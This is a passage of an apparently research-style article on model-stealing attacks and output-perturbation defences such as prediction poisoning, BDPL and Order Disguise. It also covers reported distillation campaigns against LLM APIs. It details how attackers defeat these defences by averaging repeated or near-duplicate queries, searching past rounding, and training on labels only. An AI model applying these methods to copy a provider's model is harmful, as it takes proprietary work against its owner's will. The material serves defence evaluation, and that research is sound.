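# Adaptive attacks on output-perturbation defences against model stealing

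## How a model is copied through its answers, and how altered answers are meant to prevent it

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying someone else's machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a new model on its answers. The owner typically keeps the parameters and training data secret and sells access through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns an output, often for a fee per query. This secrecy gives limited protection because the answers carry much of what the model has learned. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2022) surveyed more than a hundred papers on such attacks and the defences against them, and found that output perturbation was among the most common defences. In output perturbation, the provider deliberately alters the answers it returns so that a model trained on them performs worse, while the answers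 remain nearly as useful to ordinary users.

The model behind the API is the victim model, and the model the attacker trains is the copy. Papers on language models usually call them the teacher and the student, and other papers call the copy a clone, knockoff or substitute.

For years, model stealing was mainly a topic in research on image classifiers. In February 2026, two providers of large language models reported copying on their own services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's model Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes them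 to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in the same month, according to Just Security, a site on national security law.

These are the companies' own accounts of their competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported Anthropic's statement as an accusation in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Developers routinely use the technique itself, distillation, to train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. Google claims to have real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for customers. Neither company gives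 a figure for how much worse a copy becomes, so the public evidence on whether altered answers work has to come from research papers.

### Querying and training

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) described an attack that researchers still use as a benchmark. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one of its two extraction attacks. The attacker does not know the victim model's architecture or training data, and does not need to know what the output classes mean.

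In the querying stage, the attacker draws images at random from a large pool, such as the 1.2 million photographs in the public ImageNet collection, sends them to the API and stores each image with the answer it returns. These pairs form the transfer set. In the training stage, the attacker picks a standard network, usually one already trained on ImageNet, and trains it to give the same answers as the victim on the transfer set. A variant learns from earlier answers which images to send next, but it brought only small gains when the image pool had little to do with the victim's task, and later tests of defences mostly use the random version.

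The images need not resemble the ones the victim was built for. One victim classified 200 bird species, only about 1% of which appear among the ImageNet categories. After 60,000 random ImageNet queries, the copy reached 68.0% accuracy on the birds, against the victim's 76.5%. A plausible reason is that a bird classifier scores some species higher than others even when shown a dog or a lamp, and over tens of thousands of photographs these scores reveal which visual features the victim associates with which species. Orekondy and colleagues also used $30 worth of queries to copy a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics. The copy achieved 76 to 82% of the service's performance on their test sets.

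The reference figures for an undefended victim come from *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), a later paper by the same three researchers. The attacker had a query budget (the total number of API calls) of 50,000. Each image went to the victim once, so the data budget (the number of distinct inputs) was also 50,000. The researchers tested the victim and the copy on the same held-out images.

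| Victim's task | Images the attacker sent | Victim accuracy | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | Handwritten letters | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Small photographs from CIFAR-100 | 92.0% | 78.7% |
| CUB200 (birds, 200 species) | ImageNet photographs | 80.4% | 65.1% |
| Caltech256 (objects, 256 classes) | ImageNet photographs | 80.0% | 74.6% |

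On digits the copy is nearly as accurate as the original, and on birds it keeps about four fifths of the victim's accuracy. The copy did somewhat worse against two other victims, reaching 69.2% accuracy on pictures of clothing, compared with the victim's 92.0%, and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.2%. Knockoff Nets was still the strongest of the four attacks compared. The other three start from a small set of relevant images and generate variations on them, and the best of these reached 21.5% on the birds. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that attacks using only synthetic images need millions of queries rather than thousands.

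The experiments behind the table favoured the attacker in two ways. The copies had the same architecture as their victims, and all but the smallest networks started from weights pretrained on public images, so not all of a copy's accuracy came through the API. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Atli and others in which Knockoff Nets did less well against victims trained from scratch than against those that started from ImageNet weights. These advantages are a reason to read the figures as what a well-placed attacker can achieve, though a defence has to be judged against such an attacker anyway.

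### What the copy learns from an answer

An image classifier returns a posterior, which is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. The whole list is called a soft label when it is used as a training target. A hard label keeps only the top class and gives it probability one. A soft label contains more information. For example, an attacker who receives 70% sparrow, 20% wren and 10% finch can see that the bird looks more like a wren than a finch, which the hard label "sparrow" does not show.

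During training, the attacker measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the victim's with the cross-entropy loss. Write y for the victim's posterior on an image x, f(x) for the copy's, and k for the class:

L = − Σₖ yₖ log f(x)ₖ

The loss multiplies the logarithm of the copy's probability for each class by the victim's probability for that class, adds up the results and changes the sign. It is smallest when the copy gives every class the same probability as the victim does. With a hard label, all terms but one are zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the copy's probability for the victim's top class.

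Training lowers the loss by many small changes to the copy's parameters θ. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so the attacker steps the other way:

−∇L = Σₖ yₖ ∇ log f(x)ₖ

Each step in training the copy is a weighted sum of directions. Each class contributes the direction that would make the copy more confident of that class, weighted by the probability the victim's API returns for it. The directions depend on the copy's current parameters, which the provider never sees, so output perturbation can influence training only by changing the weights.

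A modest change to the returned probabilities can redirect a training step. Suppose the copy currently rates the bird described above as 50% sparrow, 30% wren and 20% finch. One training step pushes the copy's raw score for each class by the victim's probability minus the copy's, which is up by 0.2 for sparrow, down by 0.1 for wren and down by 0.1 for finch. If the provider instead returns 50%, 20% and 30%, sparrow is still on top, so a user who wants only the name of the bird loses nothing. But the step no longer pushes the sparrow score, and it pushes finch up instead of down. Prediction poisoning, the defence that Orekondy and colleagues proposed, chooses such changes to turn the gradient as far as possible from its true direction.

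A language model's answer is text rather than a posterior, but the same arithmetic applies if the attacker trains on the text directly. Each token (a word or piece of a word) acts as a hard label for its position, and the losses are summed over positions. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide a reward signal for reinforcement learning. In that case, a perturbed answer spoils a training step less directly.

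### Altering answers, and the alternatives

The provider returns ỹ = y + δ instead of y, where δ is the perturbation and ỹ must still be a valid list of probabilities. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, usually measured by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. In the bird example, the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, twice the probability moved from one class to another. The distance cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when no class has a nonzero probability in both answers.

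The simplest defences withhold information. Providers can round the probabilities or return only the few highest. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) noted that two commercial language-model APIs of the time returned only the top 2% and the top 0.03% of values. Withholding information did little against Knockoff Nets. On a victim with 256 classes, the copy kept 99% of the original accuracy when probabilities were rounded to two decimals, and 96% when only the five highest were returned. These results explain the interest in defences that actively mislead the attacker.

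Detection, one of two other families of defence, means watching the queries and acting against suspicious accounts. PRADA, a well-known detector, checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow the bell-shaped distribution that its designers expect of honest traffic. An attacker who sends natural photographs in random order gives such a detector little evidence, and one with many accounts can spread the traffic across them. Anthropic describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests. Output perturbation does not require the provider to identify attackers. If the provider perturbs every answer independently, an attacker gains nothing by splitting the queries over many accounts.

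Watermarking aims to prove ownership of a copied model but does not make the copy less capable. In a scheme by Szyller and colleagues, the API gives wrong answers to a small number of queries, and the owner can later test a suspect model on those inputs to see whether it repeats the mistakes. Such evidence may support the owner's claim, possibly in court, but only after the model has been stolen.

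Perturbing every answer also alters the answers that honest users receive. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a detector could switch the perturbation on only when an attack seems to be under way. Most users would then get unaltered answers, but the defence would again depend on detecting attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still lists the balance between protection and usefulness among the field's unresolved problems.

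Researchers measure utility, or how useful the answers remain to honest users, in two ways. The accuracy of the defended model matters to users who act on the top class. The L1 distance between the original and altered probabilities matters to users who rely on the probabilities, such as a clinic that sends every case below 60% confidence to a doctor. The altered bird answer doesn't reduce accuracy, but its L1 distance from the original is 0.4, and the change would have moved a case with the same probabilities across the clinic's threshold.

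### Reading the trade-off curve

Papers usually report a defence as a curve, with the copy's accuracy on the horizontal axis and the defended model's accuracy on the vertical. Each point corresponds to one value of ε. For the bird classifier in the table, the curve starts at ε = 0, with the copy at 65.1% and the defended model at 80.4%. The ideal end point is straight to the left, with the defended model still at 80.4% and the copy at 0.5%, the accuracy of guessing at random among 200 species. A good defence produces a curve that runs left and stays nearly level. A steep fall means that the defence greatly reduces the defended model's accuracy as well as the copy's.

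Orekondy and colleagues also draw the diagonal on which both models are equally accurate, and count the region above it as favourable to the defender. This can make a defence look better than it is. The undefended bird classifier, for example, is already 15 points above the diagonal, so the distance moved from the starting point is a better guide. When the vertical axis shows L1 distance instead, the curve starts at the bottom, and a good defence moves far to the left with only a small climb. Mazeika and colleagues reduce such curves to single numbers by comparing the copy's error at limits set in advance: one, two or five points of extra classification error for the defender, or an L1 distance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

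The same defence can look harmless on one vertical axis and damaging on the other. A perturbation that leaves the top class in place does not lower the accuracy plotted, however badly it distorts the other probabilities. In the extreme case where the defended model returns only the top class, it loses no accuracy, but its answers move by an average L1 distance of about 1, half of the maximum.

Neither plot shows how the curve would look against a different attacker. In the simplest evaluation, the attacker trains on each altered answer as if it were unaltered. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If it works, it moves the curve back to the right, towards the undefended copy, without further reducing the target model's utility or harming it in any other way.

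### What the attacker can do in return

An attacker can respond in several ways that follow from how the attack and the loss work. One is to repeat each query and average the answers, hoping that random changes cancel out. Augmenting the inputs, by cropping or mirroring each picture before sending it, yields several answers about essentially the same image even when an exact repeat would return an identical answer. Label-only training discards the probabilities and keeps the top class, which in the bird example removes the perturbation completely. Choosing another architecture for the copy may help because many defences compute δ on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the unknown copy, and the surrogate's gradients may be a poor guide to those of a different network. Using another optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may reduce the effect of steps in a wrong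 direction. A recovery attack estimates the clean answers from the altered ones before training the copy.

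## Random noise and attackers who repeat their queries

The simplest way to alter an answer is to add random noise. The provider adds a random number to the victim model's probability for each class and returns the result. If the provider draws new numbers for every query, the same image sent twice gets two different answers. This is fresh noise, which an attacker can reduce by averaging the answers to repeated queries.

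### Averaging repeated answers

Let y be the victim's true probability for one class, and let the j-th answer be ỹⱼ = y + eⱼ. The errors eⱼ have mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent of one another. The average of k answers is y + (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k, and its expected value is still y. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

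variance of the average = kσ²/k² = σ²/k

An attacker who averages k independently noised answers to the same query reduces the typical error from σ to σ/√k. Four answers halve the error and sixteen cut it to a quarter. An honest user who sends each image once gets the full error of σ.

Suppose the clean scores for two classes are 0.6 and 0.4, and the provider adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. The classes swap places when the noise reverses the 0.2 gap between them. The noise on the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, so the order flips in about 24% of single answers, about 8% of averages of four answers, and about 0.2% of averages of sixteen.

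The calculation depends on the errors having mean zero, which a real API can't quite achieve because probabilities can't be negative. If the true probability is 0.02 and the provider replaces every negative result with zero, the average settles near 0.09, however many times the attacker repeats the query. An attacker who knows the noise distribution can correct for this. The errors also have to be independent. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average of k answers is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which never falls below rσ². At r = 1, all the answers are the same, so repeating the query doesn't reduce the error.

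### Repeats or new inputs

Repeating queries reduces the number of different images an attacker can send. With 50,000 queries and sixteen per image, the attacker can send only 3,125. Training also averages out noise without repeated queries. The returned probabilities act only as weights in each training step, so zero-mean noise leaves the expected step unchanged. The noise on different images shifts the copy in different directions, and over thousands of images most of these shifts cancel. Querying sixteen different images once each cancels about as much noise as querying one image sixteen times, and it also shows how the victim behaves on fifteen more inputs.

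A simplified calculation makes the trade explicit. Suppose the attacker only wants to estimate the victim's average answer over all inputs. The clean answers vary from input to input with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². With n inputs and k answers for each, the variance of the estimate is τ²/n + σ²/(nk). If the query budget is Q = nk, this equals

(kτ² + σ²)/Q

which is smallest at k = 1. Repeating leaves the noise term as it was and makes the other term larger. A copy has to learn far more than one average, but it faces the same choice between more answers and more inputs.

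Repeats become worthwhile when inputs are scarce or expensive. If obtaining a new input costs c times as much as a query, the best number of answers per input in this calculation is (σ/τ)√c, or one if the formula gives less. For free photographs, that means one query each. If a medical scan costs 25 times as much as a query and the noise is as large as the variation between scans, the best number is five. An attacker who can get only, say, 1,000 scans can use any queries left after the first pass only for repeats or for altered versions of the same scans.

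Repeating queries can also help an attacker whose next query depends on the last answer. In a line search, the attacker starts with two inputs that the victim puts in different classes and keeps halving the distance between them to find the decision boundary, where the class changes. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and later answers do not correct the error.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, analysed this kind of attack as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labelled. In their setting the API returns only a class, and the defence returns the wrong one with probability at most ρ, which is below one half. The attacker asks each question r times and takes the majority answer. If the attack needs q queries without noise, it is enough to choose

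r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/p)

where p is the additional chance of failure that the attacker accepts. The number of repeats grows only slowly with q, but it grows very quickly as ρ approaches one half.

An experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggests that voting is a wasteful way to deal with noise. Without a defence, they needed 900 queries to copy a linear classifier with 64 input features very precisely, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. With 40% of answers flipped and p = 5%, the formula gives almost 2,000 repeats of each query, or about 1.8 million queries in total. The formula includes a wide safety margin, but even a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 360 repeats, or more than 300,000 queries. The researchers instead used a learning algorithm designed to tolerate wrong labels, which reached the same precision with 36,546 queries, for $3.65.

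In another of their tests, voting did not work at all. Alabdulmohsin and others had proposed a defence that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. The classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary but disagree on those close to it, where the attack sends most of its queries. The answers there were wrong about half the time, so a majority vote would have been little better than chance.

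Chandrasekaran and colleagues broke this defence by sending random inputs from all directions, multiplying each by its answer of +1 or −1 and averaging the results. The parts at right angles to the true classifier's direction cancel by symmetry, but the part along it remains because the answers are right more often than wrong. An attacker could still get a rough copy, with an error of about 0.1, from fewer than 10,000 queries. Precision was more expensive, as an error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or roughly $1,000 at the same price. The researchers still considered noise that depends on the input the most promising approach to defence.

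### Independent noise in the Model Privacy framework

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) sets out a general theory of how much a defence hurts an attacker compared with honest users. It measures the harm to users by the utility loss U, the average squared change in an answer, and compares defences with the same U.

Independent noise does badly in this comparison because it adds more error to a user's answers than to an attacker's copy. Each answer a user receives has a mean squared error of U. An attacker who fits a linear or polynomial model combines n answers, so the copy's squared error is typically of the order of U/n.

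For victims that don't follow a simple formula, the attacker learns more slowly. Let d be the number of input features and α a measure of how smoothly the victim's answers change. Under independent noise with variance σ², the best possible copy has a squared error of the order of

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α + d))

compared with n^(−2α/d) without a defence. Take α = 1, which means that a small change in the input changes the answer at most in proportion, and d = 4. To cut the copy's error to a tenth, an attacker needs about 100 times as many queries without noise and 1,000 times as many with it. With 100 features the exponents are 2/102 and 2/100, so the noise hardly changes the rate, and the attacker's main difficulty is covering the input space.

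Wang and colleagues also prove that no way of choosing queries gives a better rate against independent noise than drawing inputs at random. Repeating queries therefore helps by a constant factor at most. The exception is when the noise is so weak that the attacker learns about as fast as from an undefended victim.

The theorems rest on assumptions that a deployed classifier may not meet. They assume that the victim returns a single number, that error is measured as squared error, and that the noise is Gaussian. They also assume that honest users draw their queries from one distribution that covers the whole input space, and in most of the results the attacker draws from the same distribution. The rates describe what happens as n grows and leave out constant factors. An attacker who sends ImageNet photographs to a bird classifier is outside this setting, so the theory does not predict how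 accurate the attacker's copy would be.

A practical test supports the same conclusion, though. The victim was a language-model classifier trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments to recognise toxic ones. With no defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85% accuracy. Wang and colleagues used random shuffling as the equivalent of independent noise. With probability ξ, this defence returns the class probabilities in random order. The attacker could still build a good copy about as efficiently as without a defence. The two-class case suggests why. If the true probability is y, the average shuffled answer is (1 − ξ)y + ξ/2, which is closer to one half than y but on the same side of it.

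### Order Disguise and other dependent perturbations

Wang and colleagues propose making the perturbations of different answers depend on one another, so that they don't cancel when the attacker pools the answers. The simplest version adds the same constant to every answer. The copy then learns the victim's answers plus the constant, and its error stays near U however many queries the attacker sends. If the attacker predicts each answer by averaging the nearest stored ones, no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor. But an attacker who knows the true answers to a few inputs can measure the constant and subtract it.

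Their more elaborate proposal, Order Disguise, targets an attacker who fits polynomials. The victim in this case is a polynomial of degree p in one variable x. The attacker fits polynomials of several degrees and chooses among them with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Once the provider has received the whole batch of queries x₁, …, xₙ, it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a false degree m, at least as high as p.
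2. It computes the list a = (x₁ᵐ, …, xₙᵐ), the highest power at each query.
3. It computes b, the part of a that no polynomial of lower degree can reproduce on these inputs.
4. It scales a and b to the same length, adds them, and rescales the sum so that the average squared change is U.

The provider then adds the resulting numbers to its answers. Component b leads the attacker's criterion to select degree m, and component a makes the polynomial of that degree a poor match for the victim. Under certain conditions on the distribution of queries and the size of U, the ratio of the copy's error to U can grow without limit as the number of queries increases.

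In a simulation, the victim model was the quadratic (2x − 1)² and the attacker sent 20 to 500 queries. The perturbations were about as large as the signal. Without a defence, 20 queries gave an essentially perfect copy, and adding independent noise changed little. Of the five options tested, including no defence, only Order Disguise gave the copy a larger error than the answers honest users received.

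Order Disguise's weakness is that it assumes too much about the attacker. Wang and colleagues tried three selection criteria, but all three choose among polynomials, and the guarantee covers only attackers who do the same. An attacker who suspected the defence could limit the polynomial's degree or use another type of model. The provider also needs to see all the queries before it answers any of them, which an attacker can prevent by sending them one at a time. The perturbation depends on the whole batch, so the same input sent in two different batches would get different answers, which could help the attacker work out what the perturbation is.

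For classification, the same researchers propose Misleading Shift, which adds a constant to the log-probability of the most common class among the queries and then rescales the probabilities. In the toxic-comment test, the copy put nearly every comment in one class, and its F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses toxic comments or raises false alarms, was close to zero. Shuffling had a much weaker effect. But a constant shift leaves the comments in the same order from least to most toxic, so an attacker who labelled a few comments by hand could probably undo much of the damage by moving the threshold between the two classes.

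### Perturbations that stay the same

A provider can make exact repeats useless by always applying the same perturbation to the same input. It can generate the noise from a secret key and the input, cache its first answer and return it for later repeats, or round its outputs, which involves no randomness. Even so, a defence that computes its perturbations needs a test with repeated queries, and the designers of prediction poisoning ran one on theirs. A language model that samples its text gives varying answers even without a defence, which leaves it open to resampling.

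Neither seeded noise nor a cache stops an attacker who changes the input slightly. Changing one pixel produces a new seed and misses the cache, so the altered image gets new noise while the victim's clean answer hardly moves. Suppose the clean answer changes by at most b across a set of k slightly different images. The expected squared error of the average is then at most

b² + σ²/k

With σ = 0.2, b = 0.01 and 100 images, the typical error falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. The attacker pays for these near-duplicates just as for exact repeats, so they are worth sending in the same circumstances.

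The provider can make near-duplicates less useful by simplifying each image before computing the seed, so that small changes don't affect it. The attacker then has to make larger changes, such as cropping or mirroring. The provider can also use a perturbation that varies smoothly with the input, so that similar images get similar errors and averaging doesn't remove them. But a network can learn a smooth perturbation, so the copy may give much the same altered answers that honest users pay for.

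Rounding has a similar weakness. A score reported as 0.70 after rounding to two decimals may be anything from 0.695 to 0.705, and repeating the query doesn't narrow this range. But the attacker can adjust the input gradually to find where the reported score switches to 0.71. The unrounded score there is almost exactly 0.705, and binary search finds that point in a few queries.

Attackers who want the model's parameters can overcome rounding by querying inputs that are farther apart. To measure a slope, the attacker divides the difference between two answers by the distance between the two inputs. Rounding the answers to two decimals can change that difference by up to 0.01. If the inputs are 0.01 apart, the slope may be wrong by as much as 1, but if they are 1 apart, it is wrong by at most 0.01. This works as long as the model is linear between the two inputs.

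Some attacks don't need precise scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that rounding had no effect on their attacks against regression trees. They could still copy models when the API returned only the class, but they needed many more queries.

### The boundary differentially private layer

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence for classifiers that return only one of two classes. It combines random answers with a cache and adds noise only near the decision boundary, where line-search attacks send most of their queries. Most honest users' queries should be far from the boundary and get correct answers.

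When a new input arrives, the layer moves each feature up and down by a set distance and runs the victim on the results. With the 113 features of one test dataset, on edible and poisonous mushrooms, this can take 226 extra runs. If any of these changes gives a different class, the input is close to the boundary and the layer flips its answer with probability

½ − √(e^(2β) − 1)/(2 + 2e^β)

The privacy parameter β controls how random the answers are. At β = 0.01, the value in the main tests, the layer flips about 46% of the answers near the boundary. It stores each of these answers and returns the stored answer if it receives the same input again.

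A later survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), describes an extraction attack that the layer cannot withstand without caching. With the cache, repeating an exact query yields nothing new, but the layer still randomises its answer to each near-duplicate separately. At a flip rate of 46%, a majority vote over about 540 nearby inputs is right 95% of the time, provided that they all lie on the same side of the boundary.

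Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the width of the protected zone, however many queries it sends. Their formal definition guarantees less. It limits what an attacker can infer from two answers about whether the true classes are the same, but not what several hundred answers reveal together. The work that Chandrasekaran and colleagues review also gives reason to doubt the claim, because some algorithms can learn a linear classifier without repeating queries, provided that every answer is wrong with a probability clearly below one half. The number of labels they need grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which at this flip rate is a factor of about 200, so the attacker would need many more queries, but still a finite number.

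The 2019 experiments used a line-search attack that treats each answer as the model's true output. The layer lowered the agreement between copy and victim by up to 12 percentage points on inputs near the boundary. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of answers were still unaltered in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The agreement stopped rising as the number of queries grew. The researchers interpret this as an upper limit on extraction, but it may only be the limit for an attack that does nothing about the noise.

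*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) pointed out that even this attack could produce copies whose agreement with the victim approached 90%, given a large number of queries. In a longer version of the work, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (2022), Zheng and colleagues extended the defence to more than two classes and kept the cache. In one case they describe, an attacker used 15,000 queries to raise the agreement from 90% to 97%. The defence cancelled that gain by altering 11% of the answers, but the attacker's copy still matched the victim on about 90% of inputs.

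## Prediction poisoning and its authors' test of five countermeasures

Random noise mostly cancels out during training, so prediction poisoning uses calculated changes instead. For each input, the provider works out which change to the answer should send the copy's training furthest off course. Orekondy and colleagues presented this method, Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD), at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. It works with an existing classifier, without retraining, and its only setting is the perturbation budget ε. The three researchers also tried five ways around it.

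### Turning the gradient

MAD writes the copy's training step, the weighted sum of class directions described earlier, as a matrix product. Let K be the number of classes and D the number of parameters in the copy. The matrix G has K rows and D columns, and its k-th row is the direction that makes the copy more confident of class k. The clean answer y and the altered answer ỹ lead to the steps

u = Gᵀy and a = Gᵀỹ

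The provider wants a to point as far away from u as possible. If û and â are the same two steps scaled to length one, and θ is the angle between them, then

‖â − û‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

This is 0 when the steps point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. MAD looks for the valid list of probabilities within ε of y that makes this number largest. The length of the step doesn't affect the number, which makes sense because attackers can change the length through the learning rate.

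MAD computes G on a surrogate network. Orekondy and colleagues compared surrogates trained to about 25, 50 and 75% accuracy with an untrained one whose random weights stayed fixed, and the untrained one worked best. They suggest that a network with a high loss gives more useful gradients.

Computing G takes one backward pass through the surrogate per class, so the time it takes grows with the number of classes. On an Nvidia V100 processor, the 10-class CIFAR-10 model took an average of 8.6 milliseconds to answer instead of 1.9. The 256-class Caltech256 model took 816 milliseconds instead of 4.9, although a smaller surrogate reduced this to about 300.

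### Searching the corners

Standard optimisation methods do poorly on this problem. At ỹ = y the objective is zero and it rises in every direction, so the result depends on where the search starts. MAD uses a shortcut. The valid lists of probabilities for three classes form a triangle with the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and for K classes they form the equivalent shape with K corners, called a simplex. For each query, MAD goes through four steps:

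1. It runs the victim on the input to get y.
2. It runs the surrogate on the same input to get G.
3. It computes the angle between the clean step and the step that each corner would produce, and keeps the corner y* with the largest angle.
4. It returns the mixture ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the budget allows.

The bird from earlier has y = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for sparrow, wren and finch. An untrained surrogate rates all classes about equally, so this example gives each a probability of one third. To keep the arithmetic to three numbers, it covers only the push on the raw class scores, which is the target probability minus the surrogate's probability. The clean answer pushes the scores by (0.37, −0.13, −0.23). The sparrow corner's push is 9° away from that direction, the wren corner's is 111° away and the finch corner's is 129° away, so MAD picks the finch corner.

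With α = 0.3, the provider returns

ỹ = 0.7 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.49, 0.14, 0.37)

The L1 distance from the clean answer is 0.21 + 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.54. The push on the scores is now (0.16, −0.19, 0.04), 49° away from the clean push, and sparrow is still the top class.

The budget determines α directly. The L1 distance from y to the corner for class k is 2(1 − yₖ), so α = ε/(2(1 − yₖ)), up to a maximum of 1. For finch the distance is 1.8, and a budget of 0.54 gives α = 0.3. (The published pseudocode has a misprint here. It takes the larger of this ratio and 1, which would return the corner itself every time.)

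The corner search doesn't always find the best perturbation, because the theorem behind it holds for convex functions and MAD's objective isn't convex. Mazeika and colleagues describe the search as a heuristic, and their own defence uses a related objective that they can solve exactly.

### How the budget affects the top class

Suppose the victim gives its top class the probability p, and MAD boosts a class that had almost no probability of its own. Mixing leaves (1 − ε/2)p for the right class and gives ε/2 to the false one. The right class stays on top only if

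p > ε/(2 − ε)

At ε = 0.5, any p above one third is enough. At ε = 0.95, p has to be above 0.90, and at ε = 0.99, above 0.98. At ε = 1, even p = 1 only produces a tie. This probably explains why Orekondy and colleagues describe an ε of 0.95 to 0.99 as a reasonable range for CIFAR-10, where the defended model stays within 10% of its original accuracy.

The threshold affects the attacker's images more than the test images. Neural networks tend to be very confident about images like those they were trained on, so most test images keep their label. The attacker sends CIFAR-100 photographs, most of which show things outside the victim's ten classes, and the victim is probably less confident about those. The attacker should therefore get a higher share of wrong labels than the defended model's error rate on the test set. An honest user who sends an unusual photograph is also more likely to get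 a wrong label, and test accuracy doesn't measure this.

The probabilities also change a great deal when the top label stays the same. At ε = 0.99, an answer that gave the right class 100% comes back with 50.5% for that class and 49.5% for a wrong one. The clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would have to send every case.

### Results against attackers who do not adapt

The main experiments used attackers who train on the altered answers as if they were genuine. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, MAD reduced the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the defended model lost less than one point. The accuracy of the copy from one of the weaker attacks fell further, from 87.3% to 35.7%. On CUB200, a dataset of bird images, the accuracy of the Knockoff copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the defended model lost two points.

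Orekondy and colleagues also say that MAD can multiply the attacker's error rate by up to 85. Such factors depend heavily on how small the initial error was. The fall in accuracy to 69.8% on MNIST multiplies an error of 0.9% by about 34, while the fall on the birds multiplies an error of 34.9% by only 1.7.

The bird result looks less impressive beside the much simpler defence of returning only the species name. When the attacker had only the top label of each undefended answer, the copy was 23.4 points less accurate than with full probabilities. If those are percentage points, as they appear to be, this defence would have held the copy to about 42%, the same as MAD, without making the provider's answers less accurate. But on CIFAR-10, withholding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a defence there has to do more than hide them.

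MAD did better than random noise when both moved the answers by the same amount. On MNIST, MAD needed an L1 distance of 0.95 to push the copy's accuracy below 80%, whereas random noise needed about 1.5. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of MAD that picks the corner at random, and it performed poorly. A version that compares the probabilities themselves, without a surrogate, did slightly better, and the full method did best, so the choice of false class clearly matters.

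It's less clear that the angle explains the damage. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave the defence the copy's exact parameters and measured how far it turned each step. The average was 15.9° at ε = 0.5 and 24.9° at ε close to 1. It exceeded a right angle only at the maximum, ε = 2, where it was 114.7° and the copy's loss on test images rose during training. When the defence used a surrogate instead of the real copy, with somewhat different training settings, the average at ε = 1 was between 34° and 38° on three datasets.

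A training step that is 25° off still makes 91% as much progress in the right direction as a correct step of the same length. Orekondy and colleagues describe the effect as a slower fall in the loss, which an attacker could presumably offset by training longer. The altered answers may harm the copy more by serving as its targets than by misdirecting its training steps. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the copy reproduces the altered answer ỹ, so longer training brings the copy closer to answers such as 50.5% for one class and 49.5% for another. A copy that learns such near-ties with small errors will often rank the wrong class first. If this is the main cause of the damage, a countermeasure that changes only how the copy trains should achieve little.

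### The five countermeasures

The countermeasures test, reported under the heading "Subverting the Defense", used only CIFAR-10. The attacker again had 50,000 queries, and without a defence the copy reached 78.7% accuracy. In the standard attack, victim and copy were both VGG16 networks, a widely used type of image classifier. The attacker trained the copy for 100 passes over the data using plain stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.5.

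Orekondy and colleagues plotted nine curves, one for the standard attack and eight for variations on it. They described MAD as robust to all of them but gave a number for only one.

| Attacker's response | Versions tested | Figure reported | Same attack reported on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | Top class only | Copy 9 points worse | Yes |
| Another architecture | ResNet-34, DenseNet, AlexNet | None | No |
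| Repeated queries | Number of repeats not stated | None | No |
| Repeated queries with augmentation | Random crops and horizontal flips | None | No |
| Another optimiser | Adam, Adagrad | None | No |

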